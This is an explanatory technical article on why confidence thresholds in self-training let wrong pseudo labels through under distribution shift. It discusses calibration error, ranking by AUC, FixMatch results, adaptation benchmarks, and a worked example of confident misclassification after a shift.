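# Why confidence thresholds fail to filter wrong pseudo labels under distribution shift

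## Pseudo labels, confidence thresholds and distribution shift

A pseudo label is the class that a trained model predicts for an unlabelled input, used in place of the true label in further training. In self-training, a model trains on its own pseudo labels, usually in repeated rounds. This lets it learn from data that would be expensive to label by hand, and researchers have used self-training for decades on text, object detection and image classification. Some pseudo labels are wrong, so most versions of the method keep only the confident ones, where the model gives its predicted class a probability above a cut-off such as 0.95.

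This filter works well when the labelled and unlabelled data are of the same kind. Often, though, a model trained on one dataset, the source, has to work on a different one, the target. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Under shift, a model makes many wrong predictions with high confidence, and these pass the filter along with the correct ones.

### One round of self-training

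Take a classifier that learned twelve kinds of object from labelled computer renderings and now has to recognise them in unlabelled photographs. One round goes like this:

1. The model outputs a probability for each of the twelve classes, for every photograph.
2. The class with the largest probability becomes the pseudo label, and that probability is the confidence.
3. The program compares the confidence with the threshold. At 0.95, a photograph labelled "bus" with confidence 0.97 stays, and one labelled "truck" with confidence 0.80 drops out for this round.
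4. The model trains on the photographs that stayed, with the pseudo labels in place of true ones. If the labelled renderings are still available, it usually trains on them too.
5. The updated model predicts again. Labels and confidences change, and some photographs that dropped out before now pass.

In symbols, the network computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

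$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The pseudo label $\hat y(x)$ is the class with the largest $p_k(x)$, and the confidence is $c(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$. With three classes and scores of 6, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.976 and passes a threshold of 0.95. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

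Some methods filter by entropy instead, which measures how widely the output spreads over the classes:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.15, while 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give about 0.90. The maximum for three classes is about 1.10. When the model is nearly certain, thresholds on entropy and confidence select much the same inputs.

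Training then minimises a loss over the $N$ unlabelled inputs, where $\tau$ is the threshold:

$$L_u=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i)\ge\tau]\,\bigl(-\log p_{\hat y(x_i)}(x_i)\bigr)$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 for an input that passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expression doesn't include the true label, so a wrong pseudo label that passes counts as much as a right one.

Coverage is the share of inputs that pass such a filter, and retained accuracy, $A(\tau)$, is the share of the passing labels that are correct. If the model's confidence were calibrated, so that predictions made at 0.9 were right 90% of the time, $A(\tau)$ could never fall below the threshold $\tau$. A threshold of 0.95 would then guarantee that at least 95% of the passing labels were correct, as the people who set it might expect.

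### From Lee's pseudo labels to FixMatch

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) names Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) as the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision. Lee's method has no confidence threshold, though later papers often credit Lee with one. It labels every unlabelled image with the model's top predicted class and recomputes these labels at each weight update. To keep poor early predictions from harming training, Lee multiplies the unlabelled part of the loss by a weight that stays at zero at first and then rises slowly to 3.

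Lee explains why this should work using the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs of one class lie close together in dense regions and that the boundary between classes runs through sparse ones. Training on the top class pushes the model's outputs towards certainty, which lowers their entropy and tends to move the boundary away from the dense regions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Lee trained with 600 labelled images and treated most of the rest as unlabelled. Pseudo labels cut the average entropy on the unlabelled digits from 0.035 to 0.007, and test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. With only 100 labelled images, test error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

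The threshold was introduced to replace the slowly rising weight. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, Mackiewicz and Fisher, 2017) replaced such a schedule with a threshold of 0.968, found by a parameter search, for data under shift. By 2018, *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* described pseudo-labelling with a preset threshold as a simple heuristic widely used in practice.

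Most later work builds on *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The model predicts a pseudo label from a lightly altered copy (flipped or shifted a little) and, if the confidence reaches 0.95, trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Under the loss above, an image that passes the threshold has a loss of at most $-\log 0.95$, about 0.05, on the lightly altered copy, so training on that copy would change the model little. The model is often unsure about the distorted copy, so it can learn more from the label there. The threshold also serves the same purpose as Lee's schedule, because few predictions pass early in training and more pass as the model improves.

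Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with eight different thresholds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 250 labelled images. The table gives their measurements at the end of training, with retained accuracy calculated as one minus their error rate among the passing labels. They call the coverage column the "mask rate" and describe it as the share of images discarded, but their formula gives the share that pass.

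| Threshold | Coverage (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00 | 93.61 | 6.40 |
| 0.50 | 100.00 | 94.60 | 5.87 |
| 0.75 | 99.82 | 94.65 | 5.09 |
| 0.85 | 99.31 | 95.68 | 5.12 |
| 0.90 | 99.21 | 96.15 | 4.90 |
| 0.95 | 98.13 | 96.53 | 4.84 |
| 0.97 | 96.35 | 97.70 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 92.14 | 97.94 | 5.05 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 discards less than 2% of the images and nearly halves the share of wrong labels, from 6.39% to 3.47%. Test error falls by about a quarter. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo labels matters more than their quantity. The differences among the top few settings are small and come from a single choice of labelled images, so it is hard to conclude much from them. More importantly here, the accuracy of the retained labels stays above the threshold at every setting up to 0.97 and falls short only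 at 0.99, by about one percentage point. On this dataset, the threshold is therefore roughly a lower bound on the accuracy of the retained labels.

Confident predictions are usually right in this setting because the 250 labelled images are a sample of the same collection as the unlabelled ones. Where the model has learned to be confident, its predictions have usually been correct on similar labelled images. The labelled and unlabelled images do not have to match perfectly. STL-10, another benchmark in the same paper, has 100,000 unlabelled images, some of them from outside the distribution of the labelled set, and FixMatch still reached 5.17% error there, against 19.86% for training on the labelled images alone.

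The threshold accounts for only part of FixMatch's improvement over plain pseudo-labelling, however. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 49.78%, while FixMatch averaged 5.07%. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they used a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.95.

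### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of a dataset's inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x|y)$. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) classify shifts by which of these factors changes between source and target. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give an example of each type in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*.

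Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the relation of labels to inputs, $p(y|x)$. For example, a driving system trained in clear weather may be used in fog and snow, where the classes are the same but the images look different. Label shift changes the class proportions, $p(y)$, but not how each class looks. A diagnostic model might be trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common. Conditional shift changes the appearance of a class, $p(x|y)$, while the class proportions stay the same, as when the "car" class contains mostly sedans in training and mostly trucks later.

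Both surveys also list concept shift, where the correct labels change but the inputs stay the same. No filter that uses only unlabelled data could detect a pure case of it, because the inputs are identical. Most research on adapting deployed models concerns covariate shift, though real datasets tend to mix several kinds of shift.

### Adapting without labels

Classical domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. In source-free adaptation, only the trained model is available, often because privacy rules or limited bandwidth prevent sharing the source data, and the model adapts to the whole target dataset before anyone evaluates it. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, as each batch of inputs arrives, often only once per batch. In the continual variant that Maharana and colleagues survey, the target distribution keeps changing, and errors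 from early updates can compound over a long stream. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats test-time adaptation as one branch of a wider field in which language models also learn from feedback gathered during use.

In these cases, there are no target labels with which to measure the accuracy of the pseudo labels the filter keeps. Lee could use 1,000 held-out labelled digits to choose settings, and the choice carried over because those digits came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Held-out source data, even if still available, would measure the filter on the wrong distribution. *Your Classifier can Secretly Suffice Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports that thresholds improved adaptation, but that the best threshold varied from dataset to dataset and that finding it takes labelled target data.

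Coverage, by contrast, can be measured without labels. French and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training, keeping the model from the pass in which the most target images cleared the threshold. This is a reasonable stopgap if confidence rises with accuracy, but coverage also rises when a model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on thresholds under shift comes from four image datasets.

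- VisDA-2017, which *VisDA* (2017) introduced, goes from synthetic to real images in twelve classes. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on the Predictive Uncertainty of Models* (2022) counts 152,397 renderings of 3D models and 55,388 photographs. The class proportions shift as well: knives make up about 9% of the renderings and 4% of the photographs, cars about 8% and 19%.
- Office-Home, from *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), has around 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs. A typical experiment trains on one style and adapts to another.
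- ImageNet-C is the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, to ImageNet's validation images. As *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) sets out, each corruption comes at five levels of severity, usually numbered 1 to 5. The objects stay the same, so this is close to pure covariate shift.
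- Waterbirds, which goes back to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), pastes cut-out birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training birds of each type appear on the matching background and only half of the test birds do. A model that has learned to judge by the background will be wrong on many of the others.

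### The claim under study

A threshold can still be very useful under shift. French and colleagues adapted a classifier from STL to CIFAR-10, two photograph collections with nine classes in common. Their method trains a network to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, using the threshold to select which predictions to match. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.1% without adaptation, 18.3% after adaptation with the older time-based schedule, and 74.2% after adaptation with the threshold. For adaptation from synthetic digits to photographs of house numbers, the corresponding accuracies were 87.5%, 15.9% and 96.5%. On easier pairs, the threshold made little difference or lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point. French and colleagues suggest that confidence and correctness go together often enough for the threshold to improve the mix of labels, though it doesn't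 guarantee that any single label is correct.

The association between confidence and correctness weakens under shift, however. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, resampled VisDA-2017 to compare pseudo labels with and without a shift. With the shift, a standard score for how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones fell from 0.89 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is still far better than chance, which fits the gains French and colleagues saw.

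In the same experiment, the class proportions among the pseudo labels nearly matched the true ones when there was no shift. Under covariate shift, four of the twelve classes became rare among the pseudo labels. Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted class shares, and got 0.26. This mismatch limits accuracy. For example, if 10% of the images show knives and the model labels only 4% as knives, at least 6% of all images must have a wrong label. Such shortfalls add up across classes, so a mismatch of 0.26 means that at most 74% of the pseudo labels can be correct. The mismatch barely changed during self-training, even while the error rate was falling.

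These proportions cover all pseudo labels before filtering, so they do not directly give the error rate above a threshold. But a threshold can only remove labels. If the model never predicts a class, no threshold can produce labels for it, and every image of that class that passes has a wrong label. Joo and Klabjan (2024) write in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* that simple thresholding has dealt with wrong labels effectively when the data share one distribution, but that under shift the share of wrong labels stays high even at a high threshold.

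The claim under study has two parts. First, on shifted data, the retained accuracy $A(\tau)$ may well exceed the model's accuracy over all target inputs and still be far below $\tau$. Second, the errors that pass the threshold are concentrated in particular classes and kinds of input.

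## What a threshold requires of a confidence score

A threshold keeps or discards a pseudo label on the strength of one number. For the labels that pass to make a good training set, five premises have to hold:

1. Calibration: confidence matches accuracy, so a cut-off of 0.95 passes labels that are at least 95% correct.
2. Ranking: correct labels get higher confidence than wrong ones, so raising the cut-off removes errors faster than it removes correct labels.
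3. Scattered errors: the wrong labels that pass are spread over many classes and kinds of input, so they don't add up to a consistent wrong rule.
4. Representative coverage: the inputs that pass resemble the whole target dataset, including its difficult parts.
5. Stability: confidence stays informative while the model trains on the labels that passed.

FixMatch on CIFAR-10 nearly met several of these requirements at once. Almost all the images passed the usual threshold of 0.95, so the retained images could differ little from the full set, and few of their labels were wrong.

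Under shift, the inputs that pass a threshold soon stop being representative of the target data. In *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt*, Baghershahi and Medya (2025) studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items or whole networks of them. They measured how far target inputs lay from the source data in the model's internal representation. On eight of nine datasets, the inputs classified with high confidence lay closer to the source than those classified with low confidence. On those datasets, a threshold therefore tends to select the part of the target that has shifted least.

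Calibration and ranking are easier to study than the other three, because researchers can measure both before any training on pseudo labels begins.

### Calibration on corrupted images

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the $N$ predictions into $S$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

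Here $B_s$ is the set of predictions in bin $s$. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

ECE covers all predictions, while a threshold uses only the most confident ones. A simple inequality connects the two. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ falls on the edge of a bin and a share $\kappa$ of the inputs passes. The passing bins contribute at most the full ECE to the sum, so the average gap among the passing predictions is at most $\mathrm{ECE}/\kappa$. Their average confidence is at least $\tau$, and therefore

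$$A(\tau)\ \ge\ \tau-\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{\kappa}$$

If the ECE is 0.05 and a threshold of 0.95 retains 60% of the examples, the retained accuracy is at least about 87%. This is the worst case, in which all the miscalibration is overconfidence above the threshold, so the true accuracy may be much higher.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how ECE changes under shift. They trained convolutional networks (ResNets) on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities each, for a total of 80 shifted versions of each test set. They compared the plain network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, which rescales the network's scores using held-out clean images, and ensembles of ten networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted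 test sets.

| Training data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

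On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.288 or more. If 60% of predictions pass a threshold of 0.95, an ECE of 0.288 guarantees only that 47% of them are correct. With the ensemble's upper-quartile ECE of 0.110, the guarantee is 77%. Calibration is much better under milder corruption, and the ensemble's median ECE is low on both datasets. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

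Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better accuracy and calibration on unshifted test data usually don't carry over to shifted data. When they rotated or displaced handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that had the lowest accuracy on the clean digits was confidently wrong much less often than the others.

Ovadia and colleagues measured retained accuracy directly in a test on DNA sequences. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that also contained sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct. This test is harder than the usual adaptation problem because no available label could be right for a sequence from an unfamiliar class.

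### Ranking and the ROC curve

Confidence scores can be too high or too low overall and still rank correct labels above wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to check this ranking. For each threshold, it plots the share of correct pseudo labels that pass (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong ones that pass (the false positive rate). The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

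The AUC figures for VisDA-2017 mentioned earlier, 0.89 without a shift and 0.78 with one, come from a controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues first trained on 1,000 photographs per class and predicted labels for another 1,000 per class. For the shifted case, they replaced the labelled photographs with 1,000 renderings per class and kept the target at 1,000 photographs per class. Class proportions were equal in both cases, and only the look of the images changed. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct label, the wrong label has the higher confidence score 11% of the time without the shift and 22% with it. Liu and colleagues found similar results on five Office-Home pairs.

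The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but filtering at 0.95 uses only one point on the curve. Two scores with the same AUC can behave quite differently among the most confident predictions. On Waterbirds, wrong labels can even get higher confidence than correct ones.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

Take 1,000 target inputs, half of them with correct pseudo labels, and three possible confidence scores.

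- Score A gives every correct label a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong label 0.96.
- Score B gives every label 0.50.
- Score C gives 200 labels a confidence of 0.97, and 120 of these are correct. It gives the other 800 a confidence of 0.475, and 380 of these are correct.

With ten equal bins for ECE and a threshold of 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Score | ECE | AUC | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
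|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | none retained |
| C | 0.074 | 0.54 | 20% | 60% |

Score A ranks every correct label above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated. A threshold of 0.95 removes nothing, while a threshold of 0.97 would keep exactly the correct labels, but finding that threshold requires some target labels. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, because no threshold separates its correct labels from its wrong ones. Ovadia and colleagues make the same point about a model that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input.

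Score C is perhaps the most worrying in practice. Its ECE would seem acceptable in a paper, but 40% of the labels that pass are wrong because all of its miscalibration lies above the threshold.

### Starting accuracy and class proportions

Even a score whose ranking survives the shift intact can stop working as a filter, because retained accuracy also depends on how many labels were right to begin with. Let $a$ be the accuracy of all pseudo labels before filtering, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold. Then

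$$\frac{A(\tau)}{1-A(\tau)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

A retained accuracy of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that a retained label is correct. FixMatch's labels on CIFAR-10 were about 94% correct with almost no filtering, or odds of about 15 to 1. To raise those odds to 19 to 1, correct labels only have to pass the threshold at 1.3 times the rate of wrong ones.

The starting accuracy on VisDA-2017 is far lower. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a class-averaged accuracy of 49.2% for a ResNet trained on the renderings and applied to the photographs. To reach 95% from there, a threshold would have to pass correct labels at nearly 20 times the rate of wrong ones.

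How much coverage remains at a target accuracy depends on the shape of the ROC curve. For a rough illustration, suppose that the scores of correct and wrong labels, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width. If the starting accuracy is 49.2%, a cut-off that makes 95% of the retained labels correct passes about 19% of the inputs when the AUC is 0.89, and about 2% when it is 0.78. Real scores needn't have this shape, but the calculation suggests why a moderate drop in AUC can reduce coverage so much when the starting accuracy is also low.

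Class proportions also limit accuracy. On VisDA-2017, the mismatch between true and predicted class proportions accounts for the earlier cap of 74% on the accuracy of all pseudo labels. A close match would not guarantee accurate labels, however, because random labels in a balanced two-class problem match the true proportions and are still wrong half the time.

A threshold can push retained accuracy above 74%, but only by discarding many of the images responsible for the mismatch, which come from the classes the model predicts too rarely. In Tang and colleagues' results, the unadapted network recognised 86.4% of the motorcycles, 10.6% of the trucks and 5.4% of the knives. A threshold that removed every mislabelled knife would raise retained accuracy but leave the model almost no knives to learn from.

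### Calibration in newer vision models

Much of the evidence so far comes from ResNets, a design from 2015. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three established ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and finds that the two groups behave quite differently.

On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models are underconfident. ConvNeXt has an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer has an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues then tested all six models on 19 types of corruption at five severities. As severity increased, ECE rose for the established models and fell for the newer ones.

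They found the same split on two sets of real photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, calibration deteriorated badly for the established models and stayed about the same for the newer ones.

Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the increase partly offset their initial error and lowered their ECE. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that their confidence became a better guide to which predictions are correct. Some ended up slightly overconfident, though ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. Underconfidence is the safer error for a threshold because more of the retained labels are correct than the cut-off suggests, although coverage is lower.

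It's unclear how far this result extends. The ImageNet pattern didn't hold on four biomedical datasets, where Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. Adaptation researchers have been slow to change the networks they use. In 2026, Tang and colleagues still used ResNets as target models, which belong to the overconfident group.

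In a broader comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models across eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different stains. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. In a further experiment, they traced the gain to pretraining rather than model size. Recalibration still improved the fine-tuned models significantly, so their raw confidence was somewhat inaccurate.

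Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, can classify images without training on the task. Their calibration errors tend to be small. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.039 for the untuned model on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions, and 0.020 after tuning with its own method. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.044 over ten other datasets, and the highest error was 0.091, on satellite images.

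Low ECE doesn't guarantee many usable labels, though. On pictures of aircraft models, the untuned model in the same comparison was right 35.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.066. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was no higher than about 0.42. A threshold of 0.95 could therefore pass at most 45% of the images, and probably far fewer.

Models that generate text about images often write their confidence as a number in the answer, so the softmax results above don't apply to it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.432 for such stated confidence in a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.402 in one with 8 billion, without any deliberate shift. Special training lowered these to 0.116 and 0.081. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, but *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work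 that found persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both now old models.

Some, but not all, current models are therefore still overconfident under shift. Without target labels, it is not safe to rule out overconfidence in a given network.

### Ranking in adapted models

Calibration studies provide less evidence about ranking. Hekler et al. and Roschewitz et al. rely mainly on ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score partly reflects ranking, but it also depends on calibration and accuracy.

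Tang and colleagues offer a more direct, if limited, comparison. For two Office-Home pairs, Art to Clip Art and Clip Art to Art, they compared the accuracy of all pseudo labels with that of a high-confidence subset. The averages for five models were:

| Model | All pseudo labels (%) | High-confidence subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, not adapted | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| SHOT | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| TPDS | 64.1 | 71.0 |
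| DIFO | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| DIFO++ | 73.1 | 87.2 |

SHOT and TPDS adapt the source model using only the model itself and the target images. Tang and colleagues' DIFO and DIFO++ also use CLIP.

For the unadapted source model, selecting labels by confidence did not improve accuracy. From Clip Art to Art, the confident labels were 47.1% accurate, compared with 49.6% for the full set. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues, who found that confidence still ranked labels better than chance on Art to Clip Art. The two groups trained their source models separately, and accuracy at one cut-off is weaker evidence than a full ROC curve, so the AUC result probably deserves more weight. Still, a confidence score with a decent AUC on one benchmark may not be a useful filter on another.

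In the bottom rows, which use CLIP, the high-confidence subset was 14 percentage points more accurate than the full set, though about one in eight of its labels was still wrong. Confidence can evidently become a much better filter when it draws on a second model with different training.

### Raising the threshold on shifted graphs

The graph study by Baghershahi and Medya provides some of the most direct evidence for thresholding. They split each dataset into a source half and a target half by a structural property, such as how central a node is in its network, and froze the classifier trained on the source half. They measured the accuracy of the pseudo labels that passed at each of four thresholds. Three of the six datasets, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, are networks of web pages with five classes. The other three are datasets of molecules and proteins, with six classes in ENZYMES and two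 each in DHFR and PROTEINS.

| Dataset | Thresholds | Retained accuracy (%) at each threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 28.9, 30.2, 31.4, 35.7 |
| Wisconsin | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 41.3, 41.7, 42.2, 43.9 |
| Texas | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 37.9, 41.1, 41.2, 35.9 |
| ENZYMES | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 53.8, 56.0, 57.9, 61.3 |
| DHFR | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 73.5, 73.5, 76.4, 82.5 |
| PROTEINS | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 69.8, 69.8, 72.4, 75.0 |

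Baghershahi and Medya describe the improvement as consistent, and the highest threshold gave the most accurate labels on five of the six datasets. On DHFR, it cut the share of wrong labels by a third, from 26.5% to 17.5%. The exception is Texas, where accuracy was lowest at the highest threshold. That network has only 183 nodes, about half of them in the target, so the drop may be noise.

The ranking premise therefore holds reasonably well here, but the calibration premise fails. At the highest threshold, the accuracy of the retained labels is below the threshold value on every dataset, by 7.5 percentage points on DHFR and by more than 35 on each of the three web networks. On Cornell, nearly two thirds of the labels with confidence above 0.8 are wrong.

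Average calibration error barely reflects this problem. The frozen classifier's ECE on Wisconsin is 0.145, but its labels with confidence above 0.8 are at least 36 percentage points less accurate than their confidence implies. If both figures describe the same predictions, the inequality for retained accuracy implies that at most about 40% of the nodes passed the threshold and that the miscalibration is concentrated among them.

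## Why shifted inputs are misclassified with high confidence

A change in the inputs doesn't by itself make a model's confidence wrong. Suppose a model output the true class probabilities $p(y|x)$ for every possible input, and the shift changed only how often each input occurs (pure covariate shift). The model would stay calibrated on the target because its probabilities would be right for each input. Accuracy could drop a lot if the target contained many ambiguous inputs, but the model would have low confidence on those, so the threshold would remove them.

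Confident errors therefore arise either because the relation between inputs and labels has changed or because the model's outputs were already wrong for inputs that were rare in the source data.

Label shift is a simple case of a changed relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the diagnostic model from the earlier example, trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, gives a patient a 0.95 probability of disease, or odds of 19 to 1. In a region where 5% of patients have the disease, the odds before any examination are 1 to 19 instead of the 1 to 1 in training. The correct odds for this patient are then 1 to 1, so disease predictions made at 0.95 confidence are right half the time.

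Calibration error on source data is averaged over source inputs, so errors on rare inputs are easy to miss. Suppose that one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the source and 40% of the target, and that the model is 99% confident on it but right only half the time. If these inputs have their own bin, they add about 0.0005 to the expected calibration error on the source and 0.196 on the target. Corrupted photographs are probably an example. Noise and blur rarely change which label is correct, yet the plain networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested were badly calibrated on corrupted images.

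### A worked example

Take a single input feature $x$ and two classes of equal size. In the source, positive inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and negative inputs follow one with mean $-2$ and the same standard deviation. The log odds of the positive class are

$$\log\frac{p(+|x)}{p(-|x)}=\frac{(x+2)^2-(x-2)^2}{2}=4x$$

so its probability is $\sigma(4x)=1/(1+e^{-4x})$. The best possible source classifier predicts "positive" whenever $x>0$. On source data it is right 97.7% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

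Now suppose both classes shift up by 3 in the target domain, so that positive inputs centre on 5 and negative inputs on 1. Most negative inputs now lie above zero, where the classifier predicts "positive". At $x=1$, the new centre of the negative class, the classifier's confidence in that prediction is 0.982, but the true probability that the input is positive is $\sigma(4(1-3))$, or about 0.0003.

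An input passes the threshold $\tau$ if it lies at least $t=\tfrac14\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ from zero in either direction. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. A positive input passes with the correct label with probability $\Phi(5-t)$, and almost never passes with a wrong one. A negative input passes with the correct label with probability $\Phi(-1-t)$ and with the wrong one with probability $\Phi(1-t)$. Retained accuracy is therefore

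$$A(\tau)\approx\frac{\Phi(5-t)+\Phi(-1-t)}{\Phi(5-t)+\Phi(-1-t)+\Phi(1-t)}$$

| Threshold | Coverage (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Positive inputs retained (%) | Negative inputs retained (%) | Retained negative inputs with a wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 57.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.1 |
| 0.95 | 82.3 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 64.5 | 93.6 |
| 0.99 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 100.0 | 45.7 | 96.5 |
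| 0.999 | 61.8 | 81.1 | 99.9 | 23.7 | 98.6 |

Raising the threshold improves retained accuracy by discarding negative inputs, so the threshold seems to work when judged by retained accuracy alone. Nearly every positive input passes at every setting, while the share of negative inputs that pass falls to under a quarter. The negative inputs that still pass are increasingly likely to have the wrong label. Retained accuracy reaches 95% only at a threshold of about 0.99997, where 5% of the negative inputs pass and 99.7% of those have the wrong label.

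The few "negative" labels that pass the threshold are almost all correct. They make up 2.5% of the retained labels at a threshold of 0.95 and 0.3% at 0.999, although half of the target inputs are negative.

### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy within a class

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain how accuracy can rise overall but fall within one group. They measure confidence as half the log odds of the predicted class. They define the margin as this confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to zero, both correct and wrong.

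When the margin distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on shape, raising the confidence threshold provably increases accuracy if at least half of the predictions are correct before filtering, and lowers it if fewer than half are. Bell curves and equal mixtures of two matching bell curves both meet these conditions. When fewer than half of the predictions are correct, most margins are negative, meaning the predictions are wrong, and most of the margins left after the threshold removes those near zero are negative too.

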